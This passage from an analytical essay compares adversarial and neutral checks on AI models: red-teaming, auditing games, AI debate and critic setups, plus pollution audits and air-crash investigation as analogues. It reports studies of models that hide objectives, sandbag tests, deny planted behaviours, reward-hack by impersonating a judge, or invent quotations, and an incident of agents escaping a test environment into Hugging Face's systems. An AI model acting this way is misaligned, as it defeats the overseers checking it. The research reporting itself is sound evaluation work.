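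They did find that in all six cases red-teaming exposed harms that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, which supports the claim that red-teaming is useful. But the developers had already used the other methods, so each red team added new people and more hours as well as an adversarial approach.

Official bodies have since tried to define the practice. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, calls it third-party evaluation of safety and security and treats it as a branch of ordinary software testing. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC registered a project in April 2025 for a specification that will cover definitions and methods. The definitions still conflict, because the EU's AI Act allows internal testing, which CISA wouldn't count as red-teaming.

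Exercises have also become larger and more competitive. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest that a US government centre ran with the security company Gray Swan and other partners. Participants in such contests compete to develop new attacks, which gives them a stake in finding faults.

### What a clean result shows

Suppose testers draw 1,000 inputs at random from a model's ordinary use and the model fails on none of them. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^1000. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so the testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. A shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials.

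A failure rate of 0.3% is still high for a popular product. At ten million requests a day, it would mean 30,000 daily failures. To show that the rate was below one in a million, the testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

The limit of 0.3% also applies only to inputs drawn the same way. Suppose the model fails on one kind of request, which makes up one in 100,000 of those it normally receives. A random sample of 1,000 would miss the fault 99% of the time, but anyone who knew about it could trigger it at will. Random testing is the right way to estimate how often ordinary users will see a failure, but a deliberate search is much better at finding a rare fault that somebody might exploit.

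*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. The researchers' own test prompts didn't reveal this. Another group had found prompts that triggered it, but only through a large automated search.

When a search finds nothing, no formula like the one above applies, because the searchers chose their inputs instead of drawing them at random. The value of the result depends on their detection rate. Suppose that 20% of models have a serious hidden fault and that a red team never raises a false alarm. If the team finds 90% of such faults, a clean result reduces the chance of a fault from 20% to 2.4%. If it finds half of them, the chance is still 11%. If it finds only 10%, the developer learns almost nothing, because the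 chance is still 18%.

People can miss most problems even when they try hard to find them. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) reports on 71 people who tried to make an AI system fail, both with and without help from another AI. The help raised the average share of successful attempts from 4.0% to 14.2%. But 35 of the 71 had no success either way, and a clean report from one of them would have been poor evidence that the system was safe.

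### Games with a known answer

A developer can't calculate a red team's detection rate from real models, because nobody knows how many faults the team missed. Auditing games solve this by planting the faults. Damaska's filmed crime would have served the same purpose for courts. In these games, the "red team" usually hides the fault and the "blue team" looks for it.

In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its outputs were scored, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. The team that failed could only query the model and had no access to its parameters or training data, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026).

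All four teams had the same task, so a difference in how adversarial they were doesn't explain why one failed. The obvious explanation is that this team had less access than the others, but one team is very little evidence. Even if access made no difference, there was a one-in-four chance that the one failure would be the team with less access. The game also included no sound models, so its results can't show how often the teams would have raised a false alarm.

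Taylor, Black and colleagues corrected this second problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). "Sandbagging" means concealing an ability during a test, which matters because developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide what safeguards a model needs. The red team supplied five models, two of which sandbagged. The blue team had 160 hours of work to identify those two, then another 80 hours in which it could also train the models.

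| | Without training access | With training access |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging models caught, of 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sound models wrongly flagged, of 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Models classified correctly, of 5 | 1 | 2 |

Tossing a coin for each of the five models would get 2.5 right on average. In the first phase, the blue team wrote that only one model was fit for release, and that model was one of the two that sandbagged. Training access helped the team catch it, but the team also became less suspicious of the other sandbagging model, which it had originally flagged.

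Training a model on a single correct answer from the test worked best, restoring the full performance of both sandbagging models. But some models that weren't sandbagging also improved, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend the method for removing sandbagging rather than detecting it. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to determine whether it was sandbagging.

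The study covered ten models, five of them from a practice game, and one blue team of three or four people, which is too small a sample to estimate a detection rate. The red team directly trained its models to underperform, and models that came to underperform without such training might be easier or harder to catch. The blue team also had limited time. Later analysis suggests that further training would probably have exposed the second sandbagging model and made the team less suspicious of one of the sound ones.

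Reading transcripts and trying different prompts mostly worked in the practice game, where the red team made only a token effort, though the blue team missed one sandbagging model. These methods failed badly once the red team tried to win. An auditor's success at finding carelessly hidden faults therefore doesn't reliably predict success at finding well-hidden ones.

An opponent seems hardest to do without when a fault may be hidden. Testing how auditors cope with deliberate concealment requires someone to conceal something deliberately. But the red team in such a game is testing the auditors, who can themselves be neutral. The blue team had to classify each model correctly, and flagging sound models counted against it, as did missing faulty ones.

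### 56 models and an AI investigator

Human auditing games are slow, and people can't replay one once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They created 56 models by training each of 14 hidden behaviours into a model in four different ways. The behaviours included inventing citations about AI safety and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour.

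The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt. An attempt succeeded if another AI judged any of the ten guesses to be right.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue a piece of plain text, with a helper AI | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper AI | 53.2% |
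| Writing the start of the model's reply, with a helper AI | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper AI | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The helper AI wrote a varied set of prompts for the tool, ran them all and gave the investigator the results. With this help, the tool raised the success rate by 16 to 22 percentage points; without it, the tool had no effect. Without the helper, the investigator never used the plain-text tool in two-thirds of the attempts where it was available. As with the AI reviewers of scientific papers, the remedy was to ensure that the check took place, which a fixed procedure can do.

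Some tools made the investigator worse. Models altered to be more honest often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time following up these false confessions. Petri's transcripts helped with some behaviours and hurt with others. With them, the investigator identified models that gave in to mistaken users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 without them. But it identified models that withheld information to protect animals in only 37 attempts, compared with 60 without the transcripts.

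How the researchers trained a model mattered as much as the choice of tool. The easiest models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and received the weaker form of training against confessing. The investigator succeeded with these 51.3% of the time, averaged across all tools. The hardest models learned from examples of the behaviour and received the stronger training, and the average success rate with them was 22.2%. With these models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind future models will resemble, so a detection rate from one kind shouldn't give a developer much confidence about another.

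Every model in the collection had a planted fault, so these figures include no false-alarm rate. Ten guesses per attempt is also generous. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model and is now old. The success rates are a better guide to which tools help than to how well a current AI would do.

### Opposition or access

Auditors in these experiments mostly did better because of what they could see or do, not because they had more to gain from finding a fault. Goyal and colleagues measured the value of access more directly. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each auditor's size, the number of examples it had and how much of a model's internal activity it could see.

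In one task, auditors estimated how differently a model treats two groups of people. The number of queries and the size of the auditor mattered more than access, which makes sense because the model's outputs already contain the relevant information. In a second task, auditors had to detect whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or substituted another. Those who saw only the reported decision did no better than chance, however many queries they made. Auditors did better when they could see the model's internal activity.

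The third task was to detect lies by language models. Goyal and colleagues scored auditors on how often they rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect auditor would score 1. The average score was 0.90 for auditors with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access, 0.92 for those with 100 transcripts and a view of one internal layer, and 0.98 for those with 3,000 transcripts and a view of that layer.

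Access helped much less with unfamiliar lies. With full access and the most data, the auditors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. More data sometimes made them worse at detecting new kinds, perhaps because they became too specialized. Auditors can have the same problem as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did well on cases like those in its training and much worse on others.

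Kane and colleagues compared two ways of detecting hidden misbehaviour in the same models, one using adversarial prompts and the other using access to train the models. They first trained five models to misbehave only when nobody seemed to be checking their responses, and five matching models to behave well throughout. Ten kinds of adversarial prompt failed to distinguish the two groups. They then trained a small part of each model on obvious examples of the suspected behaviour. The models that already had the behaviour learned it faster, and this difference distinguished the two models in all five pairs.

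The method also worked on Qwen's false claims about running code. Training 5% of the adjustable parameters brought such claims to 64% of the level reached by training all of them. For two behaviours the model wasn't known to have, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero. So a fixed procedure, with permission to train the model, detected a fault that had otherwise taken a large search to find.

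The auditor has to suspect a particular behaviour before using this method, and someone who looks for trouble may be better at thinking of behaviours to suspect. Kane and colleagues also haven't tested it against other methods in a realistic audit, but their result shows that adversarial prompts can fail where a routine check with better access succeeds.

None of these experiments compared opposed and neutral auditors who had the same access. Researchers could test this by giving both groups the same mix of sound and faulty models, the same tools and the same amount of time. They would pay one group for each fault it proved and the other for each correct verdict. If the first group were no better at telling faulty models from sound ones, as measured by *d′*, the case for opposed auditors would be much weaker, even for hidden faults.

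Outside auditors often have little access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that they can often do no more than query the most advanced systems, and that the developer decides how much further access they get. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried it out in six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

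Developers resist giving auditors more access partly to protect trade secrets and private data. They would presumably be even less willing to give it to someone who gained from a bad verdict. Unless a law required developers to cooperate, insisting on adversarial auditors could mean they get less access than neutral auditors would, and so have less chance of finding a hidden fault.

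## Debate between AI systems compared with a single critique

A developer that gives outsiders little access can still set one AI system against another in-house. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed doing this in *AI safety via debate* (2018) to help people supervise systems that know more than they do.

In one version of debate, two AI agents each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each agent for winning, and one agent's win is the other's loss.

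Suppose two AI agents debate where a traveller should go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other answers Bali. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The agents pursue only the line of argument that could change the decision, so the judge hears nothing about beaches or hotels.

A short debate can settle a question whose full answer would take far too long to check. Suppose one agent, Alice, says how many prime numbers there are below a million, and must also say how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the other agent, Bob, points to that half. Alice then splits it in two and gives a count for each part, and the process repeats. After 20 splits they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only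 has to check whether it is prime.

Irving and colleagues compare debate with a single agent's answer using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge who can make only quick checks can settle the problems in the class NP by checking one agent's answer. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is a much larger class.

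The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. This assumption holds in the prime number example, because Bob can count primes too and the judge can follow the last step. It could fail if Bob can't find the flaw, or if the judge already believes the lie and won't give it up. Irving and colleagues list the second problem among their worries.

Neither agent has to lie in this version, since both may give the same answer. Many later experiments assign the agents opposite answers, so one of them always argues for a false answer.

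Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge, a program that saw only six pixels of each image, named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. In the debate, an honest agent and a liar each named a digit and took turns revealing pixels, and the judge chose between the two digits. Its accuracy rose to 88.9%, but choosing between two digits is easier than choosing among ten. When the judge could name any digit, and any wrong one counted as a win for the liar, accuracy was 74.4%. The judge would presumably have been more accurate still if an honest agent had picked all six pixels, but debate is meant for judges who can't tell whether an agent is honest.

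### A single adviser as the comparison

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a comparison for testing whether debate helps such a judge. In consultancy, the experimenters assign an answer to one AI system, which argues for it and replies to the judge's questions. In most versions, the assigned answer is wrong half the time.

A consultant assigned the wrong answer half the time is a much worse adviser than most real ones. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes an earlier study in which an AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If the judge does so whether the consultant is right or wrong, it will be right 50% of the time. If the consultant instead chose its own answer and was right 80% of the time, the same judge would be right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time. A debate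 that led to 65% accuracy would therefore be better than the first consultant but worse than the second.

Assigning wrong answers is useful because it imitates an AI system trying to mislead its supervisor. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), human judges in consultancy make many of their errors because the consultant obscures the relevant evidence. An opponent could point out that evidence.

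*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested consultants that chose their own answers. AI judges did slightly better with a consultant than with a debate when the consultant chose correctly, but much worse when it chose wrongly. Suppose, using invented figures, that judges are right 95% of the time after hearing a correct consultant and 20% after hearing a wrong one, compared with 90% and 50% after debates on the same questions. Consultancy would then be better if the consultant chose correctly more than about 86% of the time, so the choice between the two methods depends on how much the supervisor already trusts the system.

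The clearest early gains from debate came when the judge lacked information. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that only the AI debaters could read. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked the genuine quotations.

| | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
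| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

In every debate, one side looked for quotations that supported the right answer, whereas half of the consultants looked for quotations that supported a wrong one. A neutral assistant who collected quotations for both answers might have helped as much as a debate, but Khan and colleagues didn't include one.

They did find one advantage that seems to come from opposition. Selecting the most persuasive arguments made AI judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancy. A persuasive lone adviser can mislead the judge when it is wrong, whereas persuasive debaters gained more when they argued for the right answer. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) later trained models to win debates against copies of themselves, which raised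 the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points.

Debate helped much less when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. In the study by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, AI judges on such tasks did better with debate than with consultancy, but they did about as well answering the questions on their own as with debate.

### Judges who already have an opinion

These experiments largely did not test Irving and colleagues' worry about judges who already believe a lie. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose participants so that about half began with a true general belief about the subject and half with a false one. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably misjudge a statement about how the US government regulated them.

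The debates covered ten developments in science and technology, such as mirror life, which would be built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, with three turns each of up to 100 words. The five experiments had 507 participants, who chose a statement beforehand and again afterwards.

| Experiment | Correct before | Correct after the debate or consultancy | Correct after discussion |
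|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Only the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant. Carro and colleagues also combined participants' separate answers into group votes, which were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Discussion after the debate added little or nothing.

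The participants in the second row started 10 points below those in the consultancy experiment, and below the 50% that guessing would give. Some of their improvement may therefore be a return to chance accuracy. Including the two groups who read a debate before a discussion gives a fairer estimate. The percentages are consistent with a total of about 320 people in the three groups, whose combined accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%.

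That is clearly better than guessing, but the evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker. The consultancy group seems to have had only about 80 people, so the 10-point gap in final accuracy between it and the debate group could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements without having experts verify them.

Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but the drop wasn't statistically significant, and accuracy fell by a similar amount after consultancy. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed models to start from a particular true or false belief, debate significantly helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro but not the other three commercial models.

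Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The AI judges probably knew many of the facts already, so they had little to learn from the debater who was right but could still be misled by the one who was wrong.

### A critic that is free to agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the debaters choose their sides, whereas Khan and Carro assigned them. A "proposer" solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. The same model, acting as a "critic", then says whether the solution is right and why. The two can argue further before a weaker model decides whether to accept the solution. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

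The judge sees the whole problem in both cases, so the critic has no private information to reveal. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages their performance on right and wrong solutions so that a judge can't do well by approving everything. A perfect judge scores 1. The scores below come from *When does debate help a weak judge*, the researchers' own post about the work. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict after a full debate.

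| Debaters and judge | No critic | One critique | Critique and rebuttals | Judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, puzzles | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5, puzzles | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, programming | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, programming | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 31% |
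| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, programming | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 | 53% |

Debate outperformed consultancy in the first three pairings, but there was no measurable difference between them in the last two. Removing the rebuttals had no measurable effect, so almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message.

In the three successful pairings, the judges approved incorrect solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. The critic therefore made judges better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, not just harsher. A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 can favour debate even when judges are guessing. The researchers recalculated the results using the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is zero for judges who guess, and the gains remained.

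Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. One is that the critic must classify solutions better than the judge does when the judge sees only the solution. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic and the judge were about equally good at this, so the critic had little to add.

The judge must also check the critic's claims. If the objection is that a program fails on an empty list, for instance, the judge should work through the program with an empty list. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts when there was no critic, but in only 31% after a debate, when it tended to summarize the critic's objection and treat it as evidence.

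With only five pairings, it is hard to tell how much each condition matters. The two unsuccessful pairings met neither condition and also used less capable models. Judges that do their own checking may still defer too much to the critic. The Qwen3.5-35B judge almost always did some checking, but its recall (roughly, the share of cases it got right) fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this fall is probably because critics make more mistakes on harder problems.

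A better judge can provide much of the benefit of a critic. Replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B raised the score without a critic from 0.692 to 0.805, but raised the score with a full debate only from 0.833 to 0.837. Simplifying the original judge's instructions also cut the benefit of debate by about half.

The critic here has no assigned side and can agree with the proposer, so it isn't an opponent. The commenter called the arrangement "a scaffolded grader", and the researchers accepted that it wasn't adversarial. Their results are therefore evidence that a second check helps. The same model could do the checking, because the models were better at checking solutions than at producing them.

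A second opinion is less useful when it ignores the first solution. Elasky and colleagues tested two consultants who each solved a programming problem and defended their own answer without examining the other's work. This was no better than using one consultant in one pairing and worse in another.

### Reviewers who give in

In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) found a drawback to the freedom to agree when they used AI models to review code. A reviewer examined the code, and a critic then checked the review for false complaints and missed bugs. The two exchanged messages until they agreed, and only then could the model that had written the code change it.

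Qiu and Gill compared this with simpler arrangements, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role. They first counted how many of 105 programming tasks the model solved. They then tested the reviews alone on 100 real code changes, scoring each set of comments by how well it matched human reviewers' comments.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Match with human reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 77% | – |
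| The model criticizes its own code | 77% | – |
| One reviewer | 77% | 0.495 |
| Two independent reviewers | 75% | 0.503 |
| Three reviewers and a senior reviewer | 82% | 0.501 |
| Reviewer and critic | 87% | 0.457 |
| Reviewer and critic, who must cite evidence | – | 0.533 |

The reviewer and critic solved the most programming tasks but wrote the worst reviews. In one case, the reviewer approved some code and the critic pointed out a real bug. The reviewer replied confidently without citing any code, and the critic gave in, so the final review left out the bug. In another case, the critic accepted the reviewer's doubtful complaints and added one of its own.

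Carro and colleagues found a similar effect in panels of three AI judges built from the same model. When the panel had to reach a consensus, judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time, compared with 5% for those in the majority. The panels became less accurate as a result.

Qiu and Gill solved the problem by changing the rules for disagreement. A critic who disagreed had to cite the code that contradicted the review or say that it had only a concern. In that case, the reviewer had to find code that confirmed or refuted the original complaint, and keep or drop the complaint accordingly. The match with human reviews rose from 0.457 to 0.533, the highest score in the comparison.

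This improvement may be smaller on new code, because Qiu and Gill wrote the rules after studying failures on the same test. A correct complaint that no human reviewer had made could also lower the score. No group had a single reviewer go back and check each complaint against the code, so a rule about evidence might work without a critic.

In the programming results, two independent reviewers did no better than one, which seems to count against the value of a second look. A reviewer paired with a critic did better, but some of that gain may come from extra attempts, because the pair could send the code back repeatedly while the arrangements with one or two reviewers allowed only one revision. The critic also had a different job from a second reviewer, because it checked the first review. The AI system EquiReview-R reduced unjustified criticism of scientific papers in much the same way.

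In *TriAdReview*, Zhou, Dai and Ling (2026) had one AI model write technical documents and assigned two others to find fault with them, one as a "devil's advocate" and the other as a "proposal destroyer". When the writer rejected a suggestion, another model settled the dispute. The researchers ran each of five tasks five times in each of three arrangements, for 75 runs in total.

On average, the full system raised scores by 10.1% over a single model according to one AI scorer, and by a statistically insignificant 2.7% according to another. The scorers were the same models as the writer and one of the reviewers, so neither was neutral. The first scorer's marks rose by 27.6% for security audits but fell by 7.5% for requirements analysis, where the document has to cover everything the client needs. The completeness score for requirements analysis fell from 4.4 to 2.8 out of 10.

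The critics had recommended cutting parts that the client needed. Asking one of them to look for missing requirements instead reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. The exact figures are unreliable because there were only five runs per task. The direction of the effect is plausible, since a critic told to attack a document can attack only what is in it unless the instructions also mention what is missing.

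### Training a critic to win

If opposition itself helps, a critic that tries harder to win should help more. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* tests this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems in programming, logic and formal proof, and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model acted as judge and scored every pairing of a solution with a critique. To mimic training, the researchers then picked the solutions that the judge scored highest, and checked whether they were correct.

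Without a critic, selecting the answers the judge rated highest sometimes reduced accuracy, because the judge preferred convincing mistakes. Adding an ordinary critique prevented this in programming and formal proof. Replacing that critique with the most damaging of ten made essentially no difference to accuracy.

The ordinary critic was also meant to point out flaws, so the experiment doesn't compare a fault-finder with a neutral reviewer. It suggests that the critic's motive to win added little beyond the critique. Arcadia Alignment doesn't consider the result conclusive, because the sample was small and the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The researchers also gave some proposers as much extra text to think with as a debate would use. Debate did better than this extra thinking in programming and logic, but worse in formal proof.

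The results look different when a model trains against its critic for a long time. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems. A weaker model judged each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and accuracy was falling while the reward kept rising.

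In the debate version, the same model also trained as a critic, which was rewarded with the share of votes that went against the solution. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall, and so can't stop training at the right moment.

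In preliminary tests, critics that didn't train alongside the solver did no better than having no critic. This seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's result. The results probably differ because Arcadia Alignment only selected among solutions from an unchanged model, which could not learn to get past a critic. A solver in training can learn this, so a fixed critic becomes another test to train for, like the blackmail dilemmas that Anthropic used with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

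The opposed critic also introduced distortions. In early experiments with no word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured longer texts. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also left less room to explain a subtle error. Some critics had instructions to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning overrode those instructions. Late in training, the critic rarely conceded and often quibbled over the wording of the problem.

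Rebuttals helped when the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length and limiting its response to 50 words. The critic then invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply kept the judge more reliable and the solver more accurate. With the ordinary judge, a reply didn't help, as in Elasky and colleagues' experiment. Rebuttals may therefore be worth including mainly when a critic has a reason to mislead and the judge can't detect the deception alone.

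Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic to convince the judge of the right verdict, whether that meant defending the solution or attacking it. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model quickly learned to classify solutions when it acted as the judge. They used a fixed set of solutions, so the experiment can't show whether such a critic would prevent reward hacking as well as an opposed critic does.

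Training that neutral critic required the correct answers, which a developer won't have for the questions where debate would be most useful. An opposed critic can be trained using only the judge's verdict, because it is rewarded whenever the solver loses. Dewatripont and Tirole give a similar reason for hiring advocates, whom an employer can pay based on the decision alone.

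## Independent review without an opposing party

Paying an advocate for winning is useful when nobody can check the evidence, but when somebody can, evaluators can instead be paid for being right. The last premise of the argument for opposition is that no arrangement without an opponent works as well. One way to test this premise is to change who chooses, pays and checks an evaluator, without adding an opponent, and measure how much the errors still lean in one direction.

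### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports such a test in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year to measure air and water pollution and sends the results to the plant and the regulator.

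The scheme already had some of the usual protections. No audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But auditors with a reputation for leniency got more work, and plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit, which at most plants was less than the cost of taking the measurements. According to a summary of the study by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when 59% did. The auditors therefore reported at most 12% of the plants that exceeded the limit.

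The experiment covered all 473 plants eligible for these audits in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose about half for a new arrangement, in which they randomly assigned each plant an auditor and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half received 52,500.

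Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the limit. The new one cut this by 23 percentage points, or 80%. The old readings also averaged 0.30 standard deviations below the repeat measurements, and the new arrangement raised them by 0.15 to 0.21, leaving 30% to 50% of the original gap. Some of the remaining gap may not be the auditors' fault, because plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters harder that day.

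In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements. The improvement held when the researchers compared reports by the same firm under each arrangement, so better auditors don't explain it. Higher pay alone probably doesn't either. By the researchers' estimates, an auditor who switched from inventing readings to taking them spent about 26,000 rupees more per audit and received only 21,000 more. Without the repeat checks, auditors would have made more money by keeping the raise and continuing to invent readings. But the researchers introduced all the changes together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each one contributed.

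The engineering colleges that repeated the auditors' measurements at the same places were the closest thing to an opponent, but they had no assigned side, and the scheme didn't reward them for finding violations. The auditors' bonus rewarded accuracy, so they would presumably have lost money by exaggerating a plant's pollution as well as by understating it. Calling the colleges opponents would make the premise true by definition.

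The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The reduction probably required a regulator with the power to punish, but the regulator used the reports and didn't write them.

So review without an opponent can remove most of a large bias. The experiment doesn't show that an opponent would have done worse, because it didn't include auditors who were paid a bounty for each violation they found. It also concerned something another team could measure again about ten days later.

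### Accident investigation without blame

Air crash investigators cannot repeat the event they study, and they often depend on what pilots, controllers and mechanics tell them. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation, the sole objective of these investigations is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability.

The country where the crash happened normally leads the investigation. The countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft, and the airline's home country, can each send a representative. Investigators examine the wreckage and the flight recordings, interview witnesses and send a draft report to these countries for comment. No one acts as a prosecutor. The final report gives causes and safety recommendations. Courts can decide liability separately, but Annex 13 restricts the release of cockpit recordings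 and witness statements for purposes other than the investigation.

The argument for this separation is that it encourages disclosure. Suppose a mechanic fitted the wrong bolt because two kinds look almost identical. If prosecutors can use his statement, his lawyer will tell him to say as little as possible, and both kinds may stay in use. If they can't, he has less to lose by explaining the mistake. Investigators can't simply treat his silence as an admission, as the sceptical inspector did with the silent manufacturer, because they may not know there is anything to ask about.

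The best-known evidence comes from reports of minor incidents. In 1975 the US aviation regulator invited pilots to report hazards in return for limited immunity, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. The next year NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that made incident reports confidential and protected those who filed them from punishment. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an aviation industry working group, reports to Danish air traffic control rose from 15 to 980 in a year.

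The Danish law also made reporting compulsory, which may account for some of the rise. More reports don't prove that each is accurate or that flying became safer. But a rise that large is hard to explain unless people had been leaving a lot unreported.

Interested parties still take part in many investigations. After an air accident in the United States, the airline and the manufacturer supply experts because they know the aircraft best, and each would presumably prefer the other to be at fault. The investigators accept this help but exclude lawyers and insurers, and they write the conclusions themselves.

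### METR's reviews of Anthropic

AI companies' claims about their own models are hard to check because outsiders often can't repeat the measurements and only the staff know what happened in training. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models, but according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these reports still largely rely on self-reporting. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of the reports.

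METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) examined the claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. METR read unredacted drafts and internal documents, asked questions, and gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. It also planned to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but had completed only one interview by publication.

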